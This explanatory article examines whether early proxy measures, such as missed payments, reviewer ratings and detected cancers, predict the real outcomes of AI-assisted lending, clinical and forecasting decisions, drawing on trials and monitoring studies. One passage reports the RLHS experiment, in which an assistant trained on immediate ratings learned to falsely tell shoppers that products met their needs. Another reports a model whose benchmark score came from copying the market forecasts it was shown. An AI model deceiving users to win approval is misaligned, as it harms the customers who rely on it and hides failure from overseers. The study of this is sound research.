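The closest working example comes from a financial risk team at Meta, which runs experiments whose effect on revenue depends on how many customers fail to pay. The team has to wait more than 60 days to learn that number, so it built a model to predict it. Darmon and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects for 27 treatment groups in 22 past experiments. The model was poor at predicting individual cases, but actual effects increased almost one for one with predicted effects. The model predicted the right direction for 23 of the 27 groups.

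The team now uses its two scores for different decisions. It uses the predicted direction to decide whether to go ahead, applies the adjustment for past gaps when it needs a realistic range, and waits for the outcome when it needs the exact size of an effect. About 300 experiments a year use this policy, so it is practical, but there is less evidence that it is accurate. The predicted direction was wrong in 4 of 27 groups, about one in seven, and with so few groups the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. The team was also judging its own experiments, not deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation on a particular case.

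A lender could adapt the idea by linking the corrected forecast to the amount of review:

| 95% interval for the default rate | What officers may do |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 10% | Accept the AI's recommendations, with a second review of a random sample |
| Includes 10% | Accept low-risk recommendations, with a second review of the riskier ones |
| Entirely above 10% | Accept no recommendation without a second review |

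The correction doesn't change the decision for the cohort with 57 missed payments, because both forecasts, 6.0% and 6.9%, are well below 10%, as are their entire intervals. It would change the decision if there had been 110 missed payments. The uncorrected forecast would be 8.8%, with an interval of 7.8% to 9.8%, and officers could carry on as before. The corrected forecast would be 9.7%, with an interval of 7.7% to 11.6%, and a second officer would start checking the riskier recommendations.

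It makes sense for the lender to tighten its rules on the fast score alone but to relax them only when matured outcomes agree. Suppose a second review costs $15 per loan, or $10,500 a month, and the lender loses $35,000 a month when the AI's recommended loans default at 15%. If the reviews prevented most of that loss, the savings from one month of a real failure would pay for about two months of reviews triggered by false alarms.

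The lender also needs a rule for when to rely less on the fast score. With the 12 cohorts above, it might do so when a new gap is more than two standard deviations above the average, or above 0.8 + 2 × 1.3 = 3.4 points. The fast score could then still trigger extra reviews, but a good fast score would no longer be a reason to skip them. If the lender applies this test every month, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* demonstrates this problem with repeated checks by simulation.

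These rules work much less well for small groups. For the 60 loans that officers approved against the AI's advice, the gap from one cohort has a standard error of more than four points. Even after a year of such cohorts, the standard error would still be about 1.2 points, so the lender would learn whether to trust the AI's approvals long before it learned whether to trust the officers' overrides.

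### Early checks and back-testing in banks

In 2011, bank supervisors recommended a version of keeping both scores. *Back-testing*, the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, takes a long time for models with long forecast horizons. The supervisors therefore told banks to also use "early warning" metrics, starting very soon after introducing a model (text in FDIC, 2024). They called these metrics important complements to back-testing but said they could not replace it.

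In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve also told banks to track how well overrides performed, and to treat overrides that consistently improved on a model as a sign that the model needed revision. If validation was weak, it suggested adjusting the model's output, restricting its use or relying on other models.

The 2026 guidance that replaced the earlier version omits its early warning metrics and its caution that they can't replace back-testing. The Federal Reserve does say in the new text that banks should consider limiting or more closely monitoring any model they have to use before validating it. KPMG reports that the agencies also plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, which the new guidance doesn't cover.

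This precedent shows that supervisors once thought it sensible to pair early checks with late ones. The guidance contains instructions but no results, so it isn't evidence that banks that paired them made better loans.

### Accelerated drug approval

Drug regulation has a much clearer record. Under *accelerated approval*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for an unmet medical need based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

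The FDA granted 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). OncLive reported that the other 57% had failed to show one, but results for seven of those were not yet available, according to *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Excluding those seven, 51% had a confirmed benefit.

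Confirming a cancer approval can take years. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported an older FDA count of 93 such approvals. Of these, 51 had met their requirement for further study, after a median of 3.4 years. Another 37 had not completed their studies, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn the other five.

Accelerated approval may still be a good policy despite these figures. It gave patients with few other options some useful drugs years earlier, and the FDA knew that some of its early decisions would turn out to be wrong. The weakness was in how the FDA converted these approvals to regular ones. It converted 29 of the 46, although only 20 had shown a benefit, so at least nine were converted without evidence of benefit. In a larger group of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogate measures again, which means one proxy was used to confirm another without a slow score.

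The slow score had some effect, since ten of the 46 approvals were withdrawn. But Edward Cliff, who presented the study, argues in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA gives up much of its leverage over a company when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. A lender has the same problem if it lets officers accept the AI's advice because of early signals and never sets a date to reconsider. It would be safer for that permission to expire after nine months unless actual defaults match the forecast.

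A delay in outcomes can be a warning. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study in which cancer drugs received regular approval faster if their confirmatory trials were already under way at the time of accelerated approval, or if those trials showed a substantial benefit. Other differences between the drugs could explain part of this. Still, a lender whose default records for one branch or product are overdue should find out why before continuing to use the old correction.

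### Forecasts with two scores

*ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, was designed to score some predictions twice (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Many of its questions come from prediction markets and similar websites and may take years to resolve. Until a question resolved, the benchmark scored a forecast by its squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast. It then replaced this provisional score with a Brier score against the actual result.

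The crowd is a good proxy because its forecasts tend to approach the truth as the date gets closer. But the provisional score penalizes anyone who knows better than the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance and the true chance is 90%. A forecaster who says 90% gets a provisional score of 0.09, while one who copies the crowd gets a perfect score of 0. When the event is decided, the independent forecaster's expected score is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.18, so the independent forecaster is now expected to do better. Similarly, if a lender judged a new AI by how often it agreed with experienced officers, an AI that was better than the officers would look worse until the loans matured.

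Copying has turned out to be common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that when GPT-4.5 could see the market forecasts, its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It led the other AI models on market questions, but this was little evidence of its ability to forecast. Waiting for the questions to resolve doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that copies a good crowd also gets a good final score. It is more useful to compare the model's forecast with the one it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, did this for 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. None did demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. A lender whose AI can see a credit bureau's score should likewise check how much the AI adds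 to it.

ForecastBench now also publishes its rankings in two stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, an entry joins a preliminary leaderboard about 10 days after submission, when at least 225 of its questions have resolved, and the main one after 50 days. In July 2026 the best AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on the main leaderboard, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary one. The institute's analysis suggests that the early rankings are robust, but like a count of early defaults, they use only the real outcomes that arrive quickly. The preliminary leaderboard covers only questions generated from data series such as share prices, and leaves out the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

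Comparing scores from different dates has been harder. Dominus reports that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made all their forecasts in July 2024. The scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased. A lender would have the same problem if it updated its 40% and 3% default rates every year and compared the new gaps with the old ones. To see whether the proxy had become less reliable, it would have to rescore the old cohorts from the log with the same rates.

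## Whether early signals stay reliable once AI changes the decisions

The lender's two default rates, 40% after an early missed payment and 3% otherwise, come from past borrowers. Suppose a new version of the AI starts to recommend automatic payments, which take each installment from the borrower's bank account on payday. The share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first 60 days falls from 8% to 4%. With the old rates, the forecast default rate falls from

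0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 6.0%

to

0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 4.5%.

Nine months later, however, 6.0% of the borrowers have defaulted, the same as before. There is usually money in the account on payday, so borrowers who are heading for trouble now make their first two payments and default later. For every 10,000 loans, the figures look like this:

| | Before automatic payments | With them, as forecast | With them, in fact |
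|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an early payment | 320 defaults among 800 (40%) | 160 among 400 (40%) | 160 among 400 (40%) |
| Paid on time | 276 among 9,200 (3%) | 288 among 9,600 (3%) | 436 among 9,600 (4.5%) |
| All borrowers | 596 (6.0%) | 448 (4.5%) | 596 (6.0%) |

The error is entirely among borrowers who paid on time. A lender that checked only those who had missed a payment would find the usual 40% and conclude that its proxy still worked. As with the text-message reminders, missed payments still identify risky borrowers, but reducing them doesn't prevent defaults.

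The mistake becomes expensive if the lender approves more people because of the apparent improvement. The lender loses $10 per loan on applicants with an 11% risk of default. If automatic payments also halved this group's early missed payments, its forecast risk would fall to 7%, and the lender would expect to earn $30 per loan but would still lose $10.

### The surrogate paradox

In the example, the forecast benefit does not occur, but an outcome can also get worse even as the early signal improves, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. If the payday deductions left some borrowers with overdraft fees and unpaid rent, defaults might rise to 6.5% while missed payments halved.

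*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) strictly defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the proxy and improving the proxy improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when both of the first two effects are causal, because each can be true on average but hold for different people. Suppose a missed payment really does cause some defaults, because struggling borrowers can't afford the late fee. Automatic payments may mostly prevent missed payments by forgetful people, who could easily have paid the fee. Meanwhile, struggling borrowers incur overdraft charges, and more of them default.

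*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out. For automatic payments, they are:

1. With or without automatic payments, borrowers who pay on time early are more likely to repay in full.
2. Automatic payments do not make early payments less reliable.
3. Among borrowers with the same early record, those with automatic payments are at least as likely to repay as those without.

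The loan example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because borrowers who pay on time now default at 4.5% instead of 3%. The lender can check the second condition after 60 days. The third is a one-sided version of surrogacy, so early data can't test it.

Even a randomized experiment followed to the end can't show whether automatic payments saved the loans of the same borrowers whose early payments improved. Each borrower repays a loan either with automatic payments or without them, so the lender never sees both outcomes. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that considers the patterns consistent with the data and chooses the use of the proxy, here early payments, that does best under the least favorable one. If the data can't rule out a pattern in which the proxy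 misleads, the method gives the proxy little or no weight.

That caution is sensible, but the method still needs one trial that recorded both the proxy and the outcome. Researchers can then apply the result to a population with a different mix of people, assuming that similar people would respond the same way. A new version of an AI may break that assumption by giving similar people different advice.

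Outright reversals seem to be rare on online platforms, according to the experts who met in 2026. A benefit that shrinks or vanishes is probably the more common danger, and studies of AI advice in medicine suggest that this danger is real.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of training. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. Staff from Penda and from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians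 with the tool. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial".

The early signals were very good, but the patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

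The physicians' ratings also called for caution because the reviewers judged care from the notes, and the tool works by getting clinicians to change their notes. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors. Some of that fall may have come from clinicians asking better questions, and some from writing down answers they would otherwise not have recorded. Korom and colleagues also had AI models review the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, so a clinic that relied on an AI reviewer would have been even more optimistic.

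Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool and left 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed, or dying. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing whether each patient's clinician had used the AI.

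The early signals again favored the AI. When the panel rated notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The AI group did slightly worse in the raw counts but better in the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08, or 8% higher odds with AI. With adjustment, it is 0.77, or 23% lower odds with AI.

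The probable reason is that the researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, so the two groups of patients came from different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients in the analysis saw a clinician with AI. At the Pipeline clinic, only 90 of 675 did. If the AI happened to be more common at clinics where more treatments fail anyway, the raw rates would make it look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

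| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where few treatments fail | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic where many treatments fail | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The AI does better in each clinic but slightly worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic with more failures. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model shifts the clinics' estimates toward one another.

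The adjusted comparison is better but does not establish a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the AI might have done anything from cutting the odds of failure by 45% to raising them by 8%. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

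A modest benefit is still quite possible. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%, and the odds ratio would be 0.87, well inside the interval. The trial is therefore consistent with patients getting all of the benefit that the physicians' ratings suggested, or none of it. Detecting a 13% fall would require about 43,000 patients in each group, or 128,000 in total after adjusting, as the trial did, for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave a similar figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

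Other measures from the trial are less encouraging. Among feverish patients whose visits the researchers checked, 42% got the correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool also did not detectably improve the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Experts saw an improvement when they rated notes as a whole, but researchers detected none when they checked particular decisions. These checks involved far fewer patients, so they could easily have missed a real gain.

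The outcome measure could also miss mistakes. A clinical officer told NPR that the tool had prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy whom she would otherwise have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the defect might have gone unnoticed for 14 days, and the visit would then have counted as a success. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. A stronger model might help patients more, but it might also write notes that impress reviewers more, so the gap between ratings and outcomes could widen or narrow.

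### Reviewers, physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice with several early measures. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, a worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a large language model. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, anemia or a urinary tract infection.

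The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the AI's advice and said that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Academic physicians who read the notes later also preferred the revised plans. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the first physician saw a large potential harm or a large difference between the plans. The academics found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans than of the original ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. They also judged the revised plan less harmful more often than they judged the original less harmful, by 25 percentage points.

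The physicians who had met those same 59 patients saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They slightly favored the original plans on harm, by 7 points, which could be chance. In the larger group of patients whose plans they rated in a properly random order, they found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only about one point lower for the revised plans (95% interval from four points lower to two points higher).

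The AI led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. It also led them to add 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each found the condition. The share of patients with the right treatment for these three conditions did not change detectably.

Abaluck and colleagues traced part of the problem to the advice itself. The AI suggested almost four changes per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed a third of the suggestions. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer, so workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Their 95% approval rate was a very poor guide to how well they chose.

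The academics may have been right, rather than fooled by tidy notes. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have known that aggressive treatment wouldn't work for them. Nobody can tell from the study who was right, because for ethical reasons no patient was treated according to a health worker's plan. The physicians' ratings are therefore also a proxy for patient outcomes, though one based on more information. The possible benefit the physicians saw was a fall of about one percentage point in the share of plans with severe potential harm. If real, that fall could matter more to patients than a large improvement in the average note.

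### Early and late results in breast screening

The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography is more encouraging because its early and late results were both favorable. Early on, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers. Later, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers (those that surface between screening rounds), with 82 compared with 93 in the other group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The later result matters because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause illness, and an AI that found more of those would raise the detection rate without helping anyone.

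But the two results differ greatly in size. Gommers and colleagues report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, where the total includes interval cancers, which surfaced later. Together with the numbers of interval cancers, these percentages imply that radiologists detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra detections. Without AI, the other extra cancers might have surfaced after more than two years, at the next screening, or never. The 29% rise in detections would have been a far too optimistic forecast of the fall in missed cancers, and the fall of 11 is small enough to be due to chance.

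The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers caught by screening is statistically significant, but it does not independently confirm the early result. Most of the rise would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, screening would still have caught 338 of 431 cancers, or 78.4%.

Two details favor the AI. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they can spread, but were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). The researchers present these counts as descriptive, not as statistical tests. Interval cancers are themselves a stand-in for breast cancer deaths, which would take even longer to count.

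Detected cancers probably remained a more reliable early signal than reviewers' ratings because they are closer to the outcome. An extra cancer found in March can't surface in October, whereas a better-written plan helps only if the clinician and patient follow it and the illness would not have cleared up anyway. The number of detected cancers is also harder for an AI to influence, because its advice can make a note more persuasive to a reviewer but can't change whether a woman has cancer.

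### When the proxy becomes the target

A proxy is more likely to become unreliable when someone trains the AI to improve it than when the AI affects it only by accident. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Suppose the lender's developers train the AI to approve applicants who will not miss a payment in the first 60 days. Some applicants have savings but insecure jobs, and 2% of them miss an early payment but 12% default. Others have steady jobs but are careless about dates, so 10% miss an early payment and 5% default. Predicting defaults from early missed payments at the usual rates gives 3.7% for the savers and 6.7% for the careless borrowers. The AI will therefore prefer the savers, even though they lose the lender $20 each on average and the careless borrowers would earn it $50 each. The old link between missed payments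 and defaults may have been accurate when savers with insecure jobs were rare among borrowers, but an AI that selects for clean early records will approve more of them.

People can do the same without being dishonest. Officers whose bonuses depend on early missed payments might call borrowers on day 55, or set the first due date a few weeks later. During the 2025 study at Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult first showed a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to practice better, and they may be right. But the share would have fallen in the same way if clinicians had only learned which wording avoids a red signal.

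*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train an AI on its users' immediate approval. Companies train many chatbots in a similar way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The researchers built a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, which the customer could not see. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. In simulations, its ratings rose steadily during training while the benefit to customers fell below zero. It had learned to falsely claim that products met customers' requirements.

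The other version was trained with *hindsight simulation*. Before each rating, a second AI model simulated what the customer would find out after buying, and the rating reflected that. An assistant trained this way gains nothing by raising false hopes, because the simulated result does not depend on what it told the customer.

The researchers then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the assistant twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

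| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants received practically the same immediate ratings, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either one. The ratings were also a useful proxy for outcomes with only one of them, although similar people answered the same question about the same products. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the assistant trained with hindsight tended to have done better, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the assistant trained on approval.

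The experiment was small and artificial. An AI model, rather than people, supplied the ratings during training, and the assistants were small models that are now old. The results also involved no luck, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Loan repayment depends partly on luck, so a rating made after the result would suffer from outcome bias. Hindsight helps most when the result shows that a statement was false, and a lender could get much of that benefit by checking the AI's claims against the applicant's documents.

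### When a proxy works for some people and not others

A proxy can also be wrong from the start for one group of people, and an AI can then spread the error to every decision. In a well-known case, a program that offered extra care to patients with complex needs used a model to choose them by predicted health spending, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) recounts Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that the model predicted spending well for all groups, but Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

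Suppose spending averages $2,000 per chronic condition in one group and $1,600 in another, and the program accepts anyone with predicted spending of $8,000. People in the first group qualify with four conditions, while people in the second need five. Checking the predictions against actual spending would not reveal this problem, because the predictions are right. Making them more accurate for each group would not help, and Mhasawade and colleagues show that it can introduce unfairness. The problem shows up in another measure of need, such as a count of chronic conditions, that does not depend on access to care in the same way.

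A lender should check its default rates by group. Missed payments may be a weaker warning of default among people with irregular incomes, who often pay late and catch up. If the AI leads officers to approve more of these borrowers, the overall link between missed payments and defaults will change, even if it stays the same within every group.

### How rarely anyone checks

Few developers of medical AI have tested whether their products help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate for patient outcomes. Only three trials measured something that patients would notice,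 such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers looked for trials through links in FDA documents and could have missed others, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Most AI devices reach the US market by being substantially equivalent to an earlier device, a route that requires no new proof of benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward fast authorization and that insurers often pay for a device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps. As a result, researchers can compare a medical AI's early results with its late ones in very few cases.

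### What would settle the question

The lender could test its own proxy with an experiment. It would offer automatic payments to a random half of its borrowers and follow both groups until the loans matured. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 6.0% to 4.5%, it would need about 3,500 loans in each group. At 700 loans a month, it would take ten months to make that many loans and another nine for the last ones to mature. That is a long wait, but the lender could keep lending in the meantime, and half of its borrowers would already have whichever policy turns out to be better.

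While the lender waits, it can estimate how likely defaults are to rise despite a forecast that they will fall. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) calculates this probability for a new study without outcome data, assuming that the link between proxy and outcome has shifted from an earlier study by an uncertain amount. Suppose the forecast is that defaults will fall by 1.5 percentage points. If shifts in the link typically move the lender's forecast by about one point in either direction, there is roughly a 7% chance that defaults will rise instead. If they typically move it by two points, the chance is 23%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the shifts, which the lender can learn only from earlier changes whose outcomes it tracked to the end.

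One such experiment would settle the question for one proxy and one kind of change. To learn whether early signals of good AI advice can be trusted in general, researchers would need many trials that gave the advice to some people and not others, and recorded both the early measure and the outcome. They could then see whether the AI systems that improved the early measure most also improved the outcome most. They would need to estimate the two effects from different participants in each trial, so that chance differences between the groups did not create the pattern. No such collection of trials exists for AI advice. Health systems that already plan to introduce a tool like AI Consult could start one cheaply by choosing at random which clinics get it first and following patients through their ordinary records. The AI would cost 4 cents a patient, so most of the cost of reaching 139,000 people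 would be for follow-up.

The trials would also have to include AI systems trained on the early measure. A measure that passed with every other system could still fail with these, as immediate ratings did for the shopping assistant.

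## Whether a failing AI can be noticed before outcomes arrive

Trials like these take years, but a lender has to decide every month whether its AI still works. It could wait 60 days for missed payments, or it could check the applications and the AI's risk estimates, which it has on the day of the decision. Whether this check can reveal a failing AI depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

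Suppose 80% of the lender's borrowers have steady jobs and default at a rate of 4%, while the other 20% have just changed jobs and default at 16%. The AI's estimates match these rates, so its average forecast and the actual default rate are both 6.4%. Three kinds of drift could follow:

- *Covariate drift* is a change in the cases. For example, a local factory closes, and the share of borrowers with new jobs rises to 40%.
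- *Prior probability shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, while the people with each outcome look the same as before. For example, defaults double, but half of the defaulters still have new jobs, as do 18% of those who repay.
- *Concept drift* is a change in what the same facts mean. For example, rents rise, and borrowers with steady jobs now default at 8% and those with new jobs at 24%, though their applications look just as they did.

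| | Borrowers with new jobs | AI's average forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Covariate drift | 40% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Prior probability shift | 22% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

The lender can see this covariate drift on the day of the decisions, and the AI's forecast accounts for it. Under concept drift, the forecast implies a profit of $36 per loan, but the lender loses $12.

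Prior probability shift is only slightly visible in the data, because the share of borrowers with new jobs rises by two points. If the lender knew that this kind of drift had occurred, it could calculate the new default rate from that share. But among 700 loans the share typically varies by about 1.5 points by chance, and an error of that size would make the estimated default rate wrong by almost five points.

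### Why concept drift can be invisible

No check of the applications can detect concept drift if the mix of applications stays the same. The AI calculates its estimates from the applications, and a monitor calculates its readings from the applications and the estimates, so the readings will vary just as they did before, whatever happens to defaults. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 5% of months when the AI is working will therefore give an alarm in only 5% of months when the AI is failing.

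This limit applies only to what the lender knows on the day of the decision. Missed payments and complaints depend on what borrowers do later, so they can change with concept drift. If rents rise, some of the extra defaulters will probably miss a payment in the first 60 days. The lender will then see more missed payments, even though its 40% and 3% default rates may be out of date.

A study of real loans suggests that loan applications may give little warning that a model is failing. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the platform LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, though not very well.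 In 62–66% of comparisons between a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, they gave the defaulter the higher risk. But because their forecasts had barely changed, their stated probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, about as much as the default rate had risen.

Even with the outcomes, the researchers could not establish the cause. The dataset leaves out loans that were still in progress, which may have inflated the 2016 figure because defaults tend to become known before full repayments. They could also have missed a smaller change in how borrowers' characteristics related to default. When they added such changes to the data, their audit responded clearly only to the largest, which altered 9% of the labels, and only with one of three types of model.

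### A test on 590,540 card transactions

Solozobov's study, from April 2026, tested early monitoring on online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The study does not try to estimate the fraud model's accuracy during the blind period. It scores the quality of the evidence about the model, from 0 to 1, in four parts:

- *Completeness* (*C*) is the share of decisions whose outcomes have arrived.
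- *Freshness* (*F*) starts at 1 and falls by about 2% a day as the latest outcomes age.
- *Reliability* (*R*) is the model's F1 score, which is high only if the model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms.
- *Representativeness* (*P*) measures how closely current transactions resemble earlier ones.

The overall score is

*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*),

where *A* is a multiplier that falls below 1 when completeness or reliability is too low. On the real transactions, after 60 days without added drift, *A* was 1 and the score was

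0.2 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.41.

Solozobov counts 0.8 or more as sufficient evidence and anything below 0.5 as insufficient.

The study proposes seven kinds of proxy for estimating reliability and representativeness during the blind period, when outcomes are missing. The table includes Solozobov's own rating of how well each kind detects concept drift.

| Kind of proxy | What a fraud team would watch | Rating for concept drift | Tested? |
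|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores | The spread of the model's fraud scores | None | Yes |
| Inputs | Amounts and other transaction details | None | Yes |
| Uncertainty | How confident the model is | Weak | Yes |
| Disagreement | How often a second model disagrees | Moderate | No |
| Operations | Manual reviews, complaints and overrides | Moderate | No |
| Early outcomes | Projections from the first fraud reports | Moderate | No |
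| Substitute labels | Alerts from card networks, for example | Moderate | No |

The study tested only the three kinds with the lowest ratings for concept drift, so its results say little about the other four.

Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days of transactions, then altered the data for the next five 30-day periods. Random noise added to three features, including the payment amount, imitated covariate drift. Relabeling a growing share of frauds as legitimate, with the features unchanged, imitated concept drift. The proxies detected the noise in all five periods, with or without relabeling, but did not detect relabeling alone in any of them.

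The three proxies use only the features and the model's output, so new labels could not have affected them. The perfect detection rate for noise comes from comparing the altered data with an unaltered copy, which a real fraud team would not have. The noise in the first period did no harm, since the model's reliability was 0.179 with it and 0.178 without it. The proxies therefore detected a harmless change but missed relabeling that cut reliability to 0.008 by the fifth period.

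In a simulator with preset rates of decay, the evidence score at day 60 was 0.242 under concept drift and 0.418 without drift. The gap mostly reflects how fast Solozobov assumed reliability would fall. On the altered transactions, the scores at day 60 were much closer, at 0.372 and 0.408, but the gap widened later, with scores of 0.008 and 0.167 by day 150. The relabeling also cut the fraud rate to 0.2%, whereas criminals who had learned to evade the model would probably raise it.

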